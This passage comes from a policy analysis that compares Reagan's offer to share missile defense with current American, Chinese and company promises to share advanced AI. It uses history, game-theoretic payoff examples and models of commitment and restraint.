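At the same summit, Clinton and Putin signed an agreement to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together around the clock and exchange warnings of missile launches. The center was meant to prevent a false alarm from starting a war. In 1995 the Russian military had briefly mistaken a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American missile. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Joint Warning Center on Missile Launches* (2000) called the center the first permanent joint operation involving both countries' military personnel.

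The negotiators had avoided the secrecy problem that defeated the American studies of the 1980s. Under the *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, each side would report when and where a missile had taken off, its general class, its direction, and when and where it would land, but not which satellite or radar had detected it. Each would keep ownership of its equipment, and they would split the costs equally.

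The plan was to renovate an old schoolhouse north of Moscow for $7 million by June 2001, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia launch joint missile-warning center* (2000). But the negotiators had postponed the questions of taxes and legal liability, and had agreed that construction could not start until they settled liability. Russia then insisted that the United States pay taxes on the equipment it brought in and accept liability for the construction work. American officials refused because they did not want to set a precedent for other projects, and the center never opened. Fox News (2015), in a report that dates from 2001, adds that the project lost momentum while Bush's new administration reviewed its policy toward Moscow.

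Nobody thought that this center would help either side launch a first strike, and it required no exchange of weapons technology. Its collapse is the best evidence that cooperation could fail without hostility or strategic fear. Perhaps neither government valued the center enough to give way over a tax bill. Geoffrey Forden of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2001 that it would not work because Russian officers would not rely on American information when tensions were high. He thought the United States should help Russia repair its own warning system.

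Forden's objection applies to much of what the United States could safely share. Processed warnings revealed few secrets, but they were of little use to anyone who distrusted the sender. A Russian officer could have checked them only with good Russian satellites, which would have reduced his need for the American warnings.

### NATO and Russia after Lisbon

NATO and Russia tried again to cooperate on missile defense after their summit in Lisbon in November 2010, where the alliance decided to build a missile defense for its European members. Relations were fairly good. The United States and Russia had signed the New START treaty on strategic weapons that April, and it took effect in February 2011.

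Dmitry Medvedev, then Russia's president, proposed one system divided into sectors. Russia would shoot down missiles that crossed its sector on their way to NATO countries, and NATO would do the same for Russia. NATO offered to link two separate systems instead. The two sides would exchange warning data and plan together in joint centers, but each would control its own interceptors.

Anders Fogh Rasmussen, NATO's secretary general, argued that the alliance could not make a country outside it responsible for defending its members. Medvedev's plan would have made NATO depend on Russia, as a shared shield in the 1980s would have made Moscow depend on the United States, and NATO refused for much the same reason Moscow had.

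Russia also wanted a legally binding guarantee that the defense would not be aimed at its missiles, with verifiable limits on the interceptors. The United States would give only a political assurance. A treaty limiting missile defense would have needed approval from two-thirds of the Senate, which had made clear when it approved New START that it would not accept such limits. In December 2011 Congress required the president to report to it 60 days before sharing classified missile defense information with Russia.

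In March 2012 a microphone caught Barack Obama telling Medvedev that he would have "more flexibility" on missile defense after his last election. A year later his administration canceled the planned interceptors that had worried Moscow most. If Russia had objected only to those interceptors, the talks should have revived, but Russian officials kept asking for legal guarantees. They may have feared that a later president would restore the interceptors, but their requests were equally consistent with Russia finding the dispute useful.

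The talks between NATO and Russia had produced joint exercises and a shared assessment of missile threats, but no shared defense. The two sides had been deadlocked since 2011, and the project ended when NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

### Golden Dome

The United States is now trying again to build a national missile defense, which the ABM Treaty no longer restricts. In May 2025, President Donald Trump presented a plan called Golden Dome, which includes interceptors in space, and said it would complete the job that Reagan had started. He put the cost at $175 billion and expected the system to be working before he left office in January 2029.

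The first phase of Golden Dome is much less ambitious. It concentrates on deterring a strike meant to kill American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*. This is closer to the GPALS plan of 1991 than to what Reagan envisioned. But the first large tests checked the command network and software, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August. Russian generals feared those parts most in 2000, because a country that has them can add interceptors later.

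Golden Dome's progress may depend on funding. The general in charge warned in August 2026 that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress made funding it a priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). In November his deputy, Marcia Holmes, said that a stopgap federal budget was not slowing the work, which was continuing with money the government had already committed (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026).

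Trump has talked about sharing his Golden Dome missile shield mainly with Canada. In January 2025 he ordered a review of how to increase missile defense cooperation with allies. That May he wrote that joining Golden Dome would cost Canada $61 billion, or nothing if it became the 51st state. Canada already helps the United States watch for missiles through NORAD, their joint air defense command.

Trump does not seem to have offered Golden Dome to Russia or China. In a joint statement in May 2025, the two governments called the project deeply destabilizing and complained that the United States was rejecting the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Andropov made the same complaint about Reagan's plan in 1983.

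## When a promise to share a future technology can be believed

Hostility, secrecy and export controls all made missile defense harder to share, but even two governments that knew each other's intentions perfectly could fail to agree on sharing a technology that did not exist yet. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows how a commitment problem can lead to war. Because fighting is costly, there is always some settlement that both states would prefer to a war. They may fight anyway, because nobody can hold them to the settlement and one of them may later gain by breaking it. Large, rapid shifts in the balance of power can cause this even when neither side is hiding anything. A shield that only one superpower had might have caused such a shift, and Reagan was promising not to take advantage of it.

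Companies can make such promises more easily because they can be sued for breaking them. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), noted that textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. The right helps a company borrow, because few people would lend it money if they could not take it to court. Moscow could not have taken a later American president to court for refusing to share missile defense.

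### The leader's choice and the laggard's

Suppose one country promises to share a technology with a less advanced one once the technology works. The first country would then gain 100 by keeping the technology to itself and 60 by sharing it. It will share only if it would lose at least 40 by breaking its promise, perhaps through sanctions or lost allies.

The laggard has to decide years earlier whether to wait or race to build its own version. Racing gives it a payoff of 30. Waiting gives it 50 if the leader keeps the promise and 0 if the leader cheats, which averages 50*p* when the chance that the leader keeps the promise is *p*. The laggard should therefore wait only if it thinks *p* is at least 60 percent.

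The laggard therefore has to guess whether a future government will lose at least 40 by cheating, and the present leader's sincerity is weak evidence of that. A more generous offer may not help either. If the leader raises the laggard's share to 60 and keeps 50, the laggard needs only 50 percent confidence, but the leader's gain from cheating rises from 40 to 50.

The leader gains less from breaking its promise if the laggard can respond. Suppose the laggard can resume racing when it sees that the technology is not coming, which would cut the value of keeping the technology from 100 to 50. Sharing is still worth 60, so the leader does better by sharing even if nobody punishes it for breaking its word. If renewed racing cut the value of keeping the technology only to 75, a penalty of 15 for breaking the promise would make sharing worth as much as keeping it.

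This works only if the laggard notices the cheating while it can still race. The laggard must also gain something by racing late, or it would have no reason to carry out its threat and the leader could ignore it. If racing late is worth 10, the laggard would carry out the threat. Waiting also becomes less risky, so the laggard needs only 50 percent confidence to choose it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) applies a similar test to agreements to slow AI development. It looks for the kind of agreement that would give the first state to cheat the smallest increase in its chance of winning.

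It also helps to agree before anyone knows who will be ahead. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, so both might sign an agreement to share. Reagan similarly proposed at Geneva that whichever country developed missile defense first should share it. This reasoning could appeal to Moscow only if Moscow thought it might be first, but Soviet officials believed they were behind. Even if uncertainty leads both sides to sign, it gives the eventual winner no reason to comply.

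### Paying a laggard with technology

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, built a mathematical model of a bargain that relies on the laggard's ability to race. (The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs.)

The players are two states that develop AI over many rounds, one of which starts with more discoveries. In each round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. The leading state then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. Both states earn income from what they know, and each earns more from a discovery that the other lacks. At some point that neither can predict, one more discovery produces "transformative AI", which ends the race. From then on, the winner receives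 a benefit in every round and the loser takes a loss.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader fails to deliver or the laggard starts researching, they permanently stop cooperating, which usually leads to a race. The leader gains because it is sure to reach transformative AI first and avoids the harm from the laggard's accidents. The laggard gives up the prize but receives a growing stock of technology without paying for research.

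Whether both sides accept the deal depends on the size of the gap between them. A laggard that is close behind has a fair chance of winning and may prefer to race. A laggard far behind would accept, but the leader may see little reason to keep sharing with a rival that will probably lose anyway. In one of the paper's cases, research succeeds in 40 percent of rounds and one discovery in ten leads to transformative AI, so a leader researching alone would need 25 rounds on average. The loser loses four times as much per round as the winner gains. The laggard races if the gap is one discovery, and the leader stops sharing if it is three or more, so both accept only if the gap is two.

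The stakes must also be high. When Stafford and Trager cut the cost of losing to the same size as the benefit of winning, the laggard accepted the deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader, with less to lose in a race, never accepted it.

The gap matters less in other cases. If ordinary AI advances bring in little income, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out or accept a deal. If accidents are harmful enough, a leader will share even with a laggard that is very unlikely to catch up, just to stop it from experimenting. If ordinary advances are very valuable, the two states race regardless of the gap.

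### Why a promise of money can fail

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single large payment does not work, because the laggard can take the money and then race. Regular payments have a different problem. The leader keeps making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the laggard may eventually be so far behind that it would not race even if the payments stopped. The leader would then have no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing shortly before that point, and a leader that foresees the laggard's move will stop paying earlier still. This reasoning repeats back to the first payment, so the two never make the deal.

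Sharing technology avoids this because the laggard keeps up, so its threat to resume racing is as strong after twenty rounds as after one. In the payoff example, the value of keeping the technology would stay at 50 instead of rising toward 100, as it would if the laggard took money and fell behind. Stafford and Trager found that sharing can work where payments fail if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably far off. They also found cases where only payments work.

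They then tested what happens when one side cannot see what the other is doing. If the laggard can research in secret, the bargain sometimes fails, but it survives if transformative AI is far enough away or accidents are harmful enough. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two can agree that it will share one after a set number of rounds. This can also work, but the leader may have nothing new to share because of bad luck, and the laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating.

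How quickly a rival can notice cheating also matters in a newer model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that share a risk of disaster, which grows as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research. Neither firm gives the other anything. Both race if the risk is low, and both can hold back out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome is possible, and the prospect of future racing can persuade them to be careful now. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

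### What the model leaves out

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares older discoveries along the way but keeps the last one, and the game ends once it has transformative AI. The model explains how a leader could credibly promise a steady supply of lesser technology, but not how it could promise to share the decisive technology after winning. This is the model's most important limit for judging Reagan's offer.

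The model also has only two players and no war or sabotage, and it counts knowledge in equal units that real governments could not measure. In it, a bargain could hold once both sides expected it to, but racing also remains possible, and the model does not cover how rivals would move from racing to a bargain.

Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The first American and Soviet drafts would only have stopped other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Some could have built a bomb within about a decade, so they were close enough to bargain, but most were not close enough to prefer building one. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963.

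It is hard to know how much the sharing contributed. Alliances with the superpowers also reduced the need for a bomb, and the historian Dane Swango denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade. Some studies cited by Stafford and Trager found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, a risk in any bargain where the shared technology is related to the forbidden one. The nuclear powers, like the leader in the model, did not share the weapon itself.

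### Promising restraint with powerful AI

A leading country might make a smaller promise, to keep its advantage but not use it against others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make such a promise about AI that outperforms people at most or all mental tasks. They worry that other governments may expect this AI to give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way on everything indefinitely. A country that feared for its survival might attack before the United States gained that advantage. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily bring such an advantage, but fear of it could be enough to provoke an attack.

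They consider four ways a country could make its promise costly, so that rivals have more to go on than its word.

| Type of cost | When the country pays | Example | Whether it could restrain an aggressive country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | Yes, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating |
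| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops in a crisis | No |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back by keeping the promise | Assets deposited with a third party | Yes, on the same condition as tying hands |

The condition in the first and last rows is the same as in the payoff example, where breaking the promise had to carry a penalty of 40. Sunk and installment costs do not make the promise believable because they do not change what the country wants to do once it has the advantage. They cannot reveal its intentions either, because an aggressive country has even more reason than a restrained one to accept them, since avoiding an attack now gives it the chance to dominate everybody later.

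Kydd (2000) had reached a more hopeful result about trust between states, and used it to discuss how Gorbachev reassured the West at the end of the Cold War. In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can reassure each other with risky gestures if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) found strong support for the model in laboratory experiments. Patell and Guest's argument implies that Kydd's condition fails when a decisive advantage is at stake, because an untrustworthy state would also take large risks to be believed.

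Two further problems weaken even the promises that could work. Patell and Guest call one the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger, and other countries may no longer be able to impose it. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, either. The other is the type shift problem: a country's leaders and their aims can change. If a rival would lose 30 from a preventive war and 100 from American domination, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance of a change from restraint to aggression is 30 percent or less.

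The United States could try to make cheating impossible rather than discourage it. It might build AI that lacked the dangerous capabilities or refused to use them against other countries. But nobody can yet make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the United States had no other system in secret, and that the restricted one would not help build an unrestricted successor.

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and secret weapons programs. They also describe three speculative mechanisms:

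- *Escrow*: The United States would place something valuable under another country's control and lose it if it broke its promise. They suggest AI chips, which the United States could keep using remotely.
- *Active shields*: Weapons would have built-in limits that let them fire only in response to an attack.
- *Automatic degradation*: A first strike would trigger the loss of important American assets, such as the power supply to military data centers.

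The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a mechanism somewhat like automatic degradation. If any participant complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

In the hardest case, other countries are sure that the United States will get a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them. Patell and Guest say their measures would probably not completely reassure those countries. A credible promise might still be possible, but it would take a large political effort and technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a case they consider more realistic, in which rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States would get it, and what it would do with it. A promise then only has to reduce a rival's fear enough to prevent a war.

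Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more skeptical about commitments. They argue that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and that the United States and China should instead agree not to build superintelligence, with each checking on the other. In their view neither country would want to cheat if it expected the other to comply, because a race would be so dangerous. Suppose that restraint on both sides is worth 10 to each, racing on both sides is worth 1, and a country that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is at least one-ninth likely to do so. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did, contrary to their argument.)

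If they are right about the dangers, inspection could be enough for an agreement not to build a technology. It would not be enough for a promise to share one if the leading side still preferred to keep it, because the lagging side would also need some way to respond to what the inspectors found.

### Missiles first, shield later

In Reagan's fuller versions of the offer, the Soviet Union would have scrapped its ballistic missiles before it received the defense. Those missiles were its main way of responding to a broken promise, because they made an unshared shield less valuable to the United States. In the payoff example, giving them up first would be like raising the value of keeping the technology from 50 back toward 100, so only a penalty could make the United States share.

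The United States would have scrapped its ballistic missiles too, and the Soviets could have threatened to rebuild theirs. Both facts would have reduced the value of keeping the shield. If they cut that value to 70, a penalty of 10 would have been enough.

Reversing the order would have created the problem Weinberger had raised and made sharing worth less to the United States. If sharing was worth only 40, against 50 for keeping the shield, it would again have taken a penalty of 10 to make the United States share. Perhaps neither order would have removed the temptation completely.

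The Soviet Union could have cut its missiles in stages and received another part of the shield after each cut. Either side could then have stopped as soon as the other failed to deliver, without losing much. Schelling made a similar argument about threats, which he said are easier to believe if one can split them into a series of small ones and carry out the first few as a demonstration. But in 1986 the United States had no shield to deliver, and handing one over piece by piece might also have created the dangerous intermediate stage that worried OTA.

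Under Stafford and Trager's model, the United States might have offered older or less sensitive technology every year from 1986 in return for Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union would have received something at once and kept its ability to resume the race. But American policy ruled out sharing much of the technology the Soviets wanted most. A more serious problem is that the laggard in the model accepts that the leader will win the prize alone, while Moscow feared an American shield without a Soviet one.

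Patell and Guest's mechanisms would have addressed that fear more directly. If American interceptors could work only after the other side had fired first, A's shield in the earlier example would have stayed off after a first strike by A, and all 500 of B's remaining warheads would have got through instead of 100. The shield would still have protected A against an attack by B. But the system would have had to identify within minutes who had started the war, and the Soviets would have needed to check that nobody had hidden a way around the restriction. Carlucci's officials had already found that such checks would expose the software to an enemy.

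Gorbachev's 1988 proposal to link cuts in strategic weapons to the ABM Treaty was simpler because it punished a breach almost automatically and needed no new technology.

Moscow did not face Patell and Guest's hardest case, because Soviet officials thought a full American shield was decades away. They had time to watch what the Americans did and could negotiate without believing Reagan's promise. In 1987 they signed the treaty on medium-range missiles without any agreement on sharing missile defense.

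## Promises to share future AI capabilities

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has promised since its early days to spread the benefits of artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, wants democracies to offer those benefits to countries that support them. China has proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI, and two academics want China and the United States to build advanced AI together. Like Reagan's offer, these proposals all concern unfinished technology.

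None of the American proposals refers to Reagan's offer. Amodei compared his own to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1950s program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) mentions the Geneva summit, but only to retell how Reagan asked Gorbachev whether their countries would unite against invading aliens. It does not mention Reagan's promise at the same summit to share missile defense. The parallels with SDI drawn here are therefore this report's own inferences.

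### OpenAI's changing promise

OpenAI's first promise was its most precise. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reprinted, the company said it wanted the benefits of AI to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" and spoke of sharing openly with a larger community. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) notes that by 2024 the company had cut the statement to one sentence, saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI) should benefit "all of humanity". An uneven distribution would have broken the first promise but could satisfy the second, as long as everybody gained something. Reagan's offer became less precise in the same way in July 1986, when sharing "its ABM system" became sharing "the benefits".

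OpenAI gave more detail in its Charter, published in 2018 and still displayed. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It commits OpenAI to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid helping anyone concentrate power unduly. It does not specify what people would receive, or what they could do if they received nothing. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research in future for safety and security reasons, so it was promising benefits rather than technology.

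The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. This would be a real sacrifice, since OpenAI would have to stop competing when AGI was close. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival's values qualified, and it left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so a rival would be unwise to rely on the commitment.

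The pledge still seems to be in force. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring into a more conventional business, lists it and the rest of the Charter among the commitments that survived. The group's table also shows that OpenAI's nonprofit parent did not keep the right to govern AGI once it exists.

In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out new principles that aim to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible" (Altman 2026, *Our principles*). He does not repeat the pledge to stop and assist, and he foresees times when OpenAI may have to give people less freedom to use AI to make society more resilient. He promises to explain any change of principles. This is more candid than anything Reagan said about his successors, but it also means that OpenAI has reserved the right to change its principles.

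Two months later Altman and Jakub Pachocki, a senior colleague, named three main goals for OpenAI, one of which was to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gives no date for this goal, though it does for another, suggesting that AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. The personal AGI goal is easy to test, because people can tell whether they have one.

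OpenAI is some way from passing this test, partly because AGI is unfinished. It also bars users in China, though Chinese customers could still reach its models through Microsoft's cloud service, according to Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's proposal is closer to Reagan's because it concerns states and military power. He made it in an October 2024 essay, in a passage that the physicist Max Tegmark quotes to attack it (*The Hopium Wars*, 2024). Under Amodei's proposal, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" while offering to distribute the benefits of AI, "the carrot", to more and more countries in return for their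 support.

Reagan offered to share missile defense so that nobody would have superiority, whereas Amodei openly says he would share AI capabilities to win support for superiority.

This gives the coalition a motive to keep its promise to countries that have not yet chosen a side. In the payoff example, the leader gains 40 by breaking its promise, so the coalition should keep its word if cheating one member would scare off possible members whose combined support is worth more than 40. But this motive weakens as fewer countries are left to recruit, and the adversaries are supposed to join last. Amodei writes that they would eventually be better off if they "give up competing with democracies in order to receive all the benefits". By then they would be weak, and the coalition would have no other countries left to scare off by breaking its promise.

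Like Amodei, Reagan wanted the other side to give up its main strength before it received its share. But Reagan would have scrapped American ballistic missiles at the same time, whereas Amodei's coalition would keep its military lead.

Amodei published a more detailed version in June 2026, proposing that members freely share chips and the equipment for making them, defend each other against adversaries' AI, and coordinate their rules so that new drugs and other benefits spread faster. Members would keep full authority over their own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would join.

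For a friendly country, this is better than the 2024 offer. It includes technology as well as benefits, and the technology already exists, so a new member could see within months whether the chips were arriving. Amodei does not offer members the AI models themselves.

Reagan asked the Soviet Union to scrap its missiles but not to change its political system. Amodei's terms for China are far more demanding. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he opposes selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chip-making tools or datacenters, and wants democracies strong enough to contain autocracies and limit what they do with AI. He also raises the possibility that people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once AI is powerful. China's present leaders would have little reason to accept these terms even if they were certain that the coalition would keep its promise.

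Tegmark thinks the plan would practically guarantee that China races too, and that both sides would neglect safety. He calls this a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either finishes, because he expects people to lose control of AGI if they build it soon. If he is right, there would be no benefits to share. He would rather each country, out of self-interest, ban AI that its developers cannot control and use other AI.

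Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, doubt that America's lead over China would last. They think that export controls have slowed China but cannot stop a country with so many skilled engineers, and that Chinese models match the best American ones within months. Amodei emphasizes chips, in which he thinks China is several years behind. Both could be right, and which gap matters more depends on whether power comes from having the best model or from running many copies of it. Brundage and Werner want Washington to assure Beijing that the United States does not mean to undermine the Chinese government's authority. They warn that without this assurance, Beijing might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

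### What China has offered and answered

China made its own proposal on 26 July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang opened a conference in Shanghai with a plan for governing AI globally and a call for a World AI Cooperation Organization. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the plan covers international cooperation, technology sharing and common rules. They dismiss it as a way for a country that is behind to slow the leader and acquire its technology, and they expect China to ignore any rules it signs. (They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section that describes the plan, which is another reason to treat its account of Chinese motives with care.)

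A country that is behind in AI gives up less than the leader by proposing that everybody share, but Chinese companies have already shared something. In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone could download and run it. Dodge and Hochberg see this as an attempt to damage American companies that charge for their models. If so, other countries can count on such releases for as long as China is behind and gains from them. Nobody knows what Chinese companies would do if they took the lead.

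Amodei changed his emphasis in September 2026, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down the improvement of AI models so that work on their risks can keep up. Chinese state media quickly responded with Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called Amodei's argument hostile, groundless and contradictory. Amodei had acknowledged that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation, but he had also recommended measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

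Gorbachev made much the same complaint about Reagan's letter of July 1986. But Xiang is not an official, and a newspaper controlled by the Communist Party prints what Beijing is willing to let people read. The Soviet leadership's better reasons for refusing Reagan, such as the belief that two shields would be worse than none, became known only when historians found its private papers, and the equivalent Chinese papers are closed.

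### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib argue that because any number of people can use the same software at once, the United States could give China a copy of its best model at almost no cost, and China would catch up immediately. If each country always did this for the other, neither could gain a decisive military advantage. But they think a simple promise to share would not be credible, because a country could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one.

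The proposed solution is a joint laboratory that merges a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it so that it stayed ahead of everyone else. It would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running AI roughly equally, since a country with one ten-thousandth as many chips could run only one ten-thousandth as many copies.

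This resembles George Keyworth's 1985 proposal for joint control of SDI, but it avoids the flaw that caused his plan to fail. Both governments would have had to control a single shield together during an attack, whereas each country could keep a copy of a joint model and run it without asking the other. If the partnership collapsed, both would still have the last joint model and staff who knew how it was made, so each could continue alone.

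The laboratory protects both countries only while it is the best in the world, and either government could still secretly hold back chips and researchers to build a better one of its own. Goldstein and Salib rely on the laboratory's talent and money to keep it ahead. They do not describe any inspections or say who would run the laboratory.

Equal computing power might be the hardest term for Washington to accept. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but the United States cannot use a chip that is in China. If, hypothetically, the United States had 80 percent of the two countries' chips and China had 20 percent, the United States would have to hand over more than a third of its chips to make the shares equal.

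In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that nobody build superintelligence yet, which avoids the question of sharing it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and requires anyone with more than 16 advanced chips to keep them in monitored facilities. Countries that joined could get access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. This promise is easier to believe than most because the infrastructure already exists. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for the deal is missing.

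The table compares the terms of the promises to share.

| Promise | What others would get | When | Who is bound | What they give up first | If the leader stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | Unspecified benefits of AGI | Once AGI exists | OpenAI | Nothing | They have no remedy |
| OpenAI's goals, 2026 | A "personal AGI" each | No date | Nobody, since it is a goal | Nothing | They lose the service |
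| Amodei, 2024 | Benefits of powerful AI | As they join | A coalition that does not exist yet | Rivals stop competing, others lend support | The coalition keeps its military lead |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Chips, chip-making equipment, defense and faster access to benefits | On joining | Member governments | AI-powered repression | They keep the chips they have |
| China, 2025 | Cooperation and technology | Not stated by Dodge and Hochberg | Members of a proposed organization | Not stated | Not stated |
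| Joint laboratory, 2025 | The models and half the computing power | As the laboratory works | Both governments | The leader's advantage | Each keeps the last model |

### Chips as the new milk factories

Gorbachev judged Reagan's offer by what the United States would sell him, and a Chinese official can judge an American promise to share AI the same way. The United States restricts exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Amodei credits these controls with much of the American lead and wants Congress to tighten them. Anthropic argues that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In July 2026 the company called for tighter controls because it said Chinese rivals were closing the gap by unauthorized distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of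 a better one (Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

US controls on chip exports to China are consistent with Amodei's offer, because his plan includes denying chips to adversaries. They are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's goal of a personal AGI for everyone on Earth, because running AGIs for more than a billion people in China would take many chips. The controls would also weaken a promise to give China only the models. A country short of chips could not make full use of American models, just as Soviet factories could not have turned American designs into a working missile shield.

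Export controls can give a laggard more reason to wait for promised technology, but they can also give the leader less reason to keep the promise. In the payoff example, a laggard that could still race late needed to be 50 percent confident in the promise before it would wait. If a chip shortage halved the value of racing, from 30 to 15 now and from 10 to 5 later, the laggard would need to be only 22 percent confident. But its threat to resume racing would also be weaker. Withholding the technology might then be worth 75 to the leader instead of 50, which is more than the 60 it would get from sharing.

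In practice, the export controls don't block all access to restricted chips. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with fraud over servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, which found at least eleven organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services instead of buying them. They want stricter enforcement, but getting around the controls also helps China keep up, which preserves its ability to respond to a broken promise.

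Friendly countries have also had reason to wonder about American terms. The Biden administration wrote a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The withdrawal made chips easier to get, but it showed how quickly a new president can change the terms. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the press obtained a State Department letter warning 35 partner countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives. The letter turned Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the AI supply chain, into something close to the coalition Amodei had described, since members must now stay out of Chinese AI initiatives to remain in the pact.

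### Where the comparison with a shield fails

Some AI already exists, whereas Reagan had no shield to deliver. An AI company can give a country access to this year's model, then to next year's, and each delivery is evidence that the next will come. This makes promises of ordinary AI services much easier to believe than Reagan's promise was. The arrangement is close to the bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, where the leader keeps compensating the laggard with older discoveries.

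But access is easy to withdraw. By July 2026, foreign customers had already had their access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models briefly restricted. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who designed Pax Silica, said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe (Seth 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). Even if that was a good reason, every country that depends on American models learned that it could lose them at short notice. A country that closed its own AI laboratories in exchange for access could lose that access in a day and need years to rebuild the laboratories. Access therefore gives the recipient good evidence about the near future but very little protection in a crisis.

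Once a country has a copy of a model's weights, the giver cannot take it back, and the recipient does not depend on a rival for spare parts as it would with a shared missile shield. But the giver can hand over old weights and keep new ones, and the recipient may not know that better ones exist. As with missile defense, the form of sharing that would most reassure the recipient also worries the giver most. A country that leads in AI has good reason to refuse to share weights, because a company that runs its own model can try to block dangerous uses but cannot do so after giving the weights away.

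Distillation blurs the line between sharing access to an AI model and sharing the ability to build one. Buying protection from an American missile shield would not have taught the buyer to build one, but somebody who buys a model's answers can use them to train another model. This should make promises of access somewhat more believable to those who are behind, because access helps them keep up. It also makes leaders less willing to give access to rivals.

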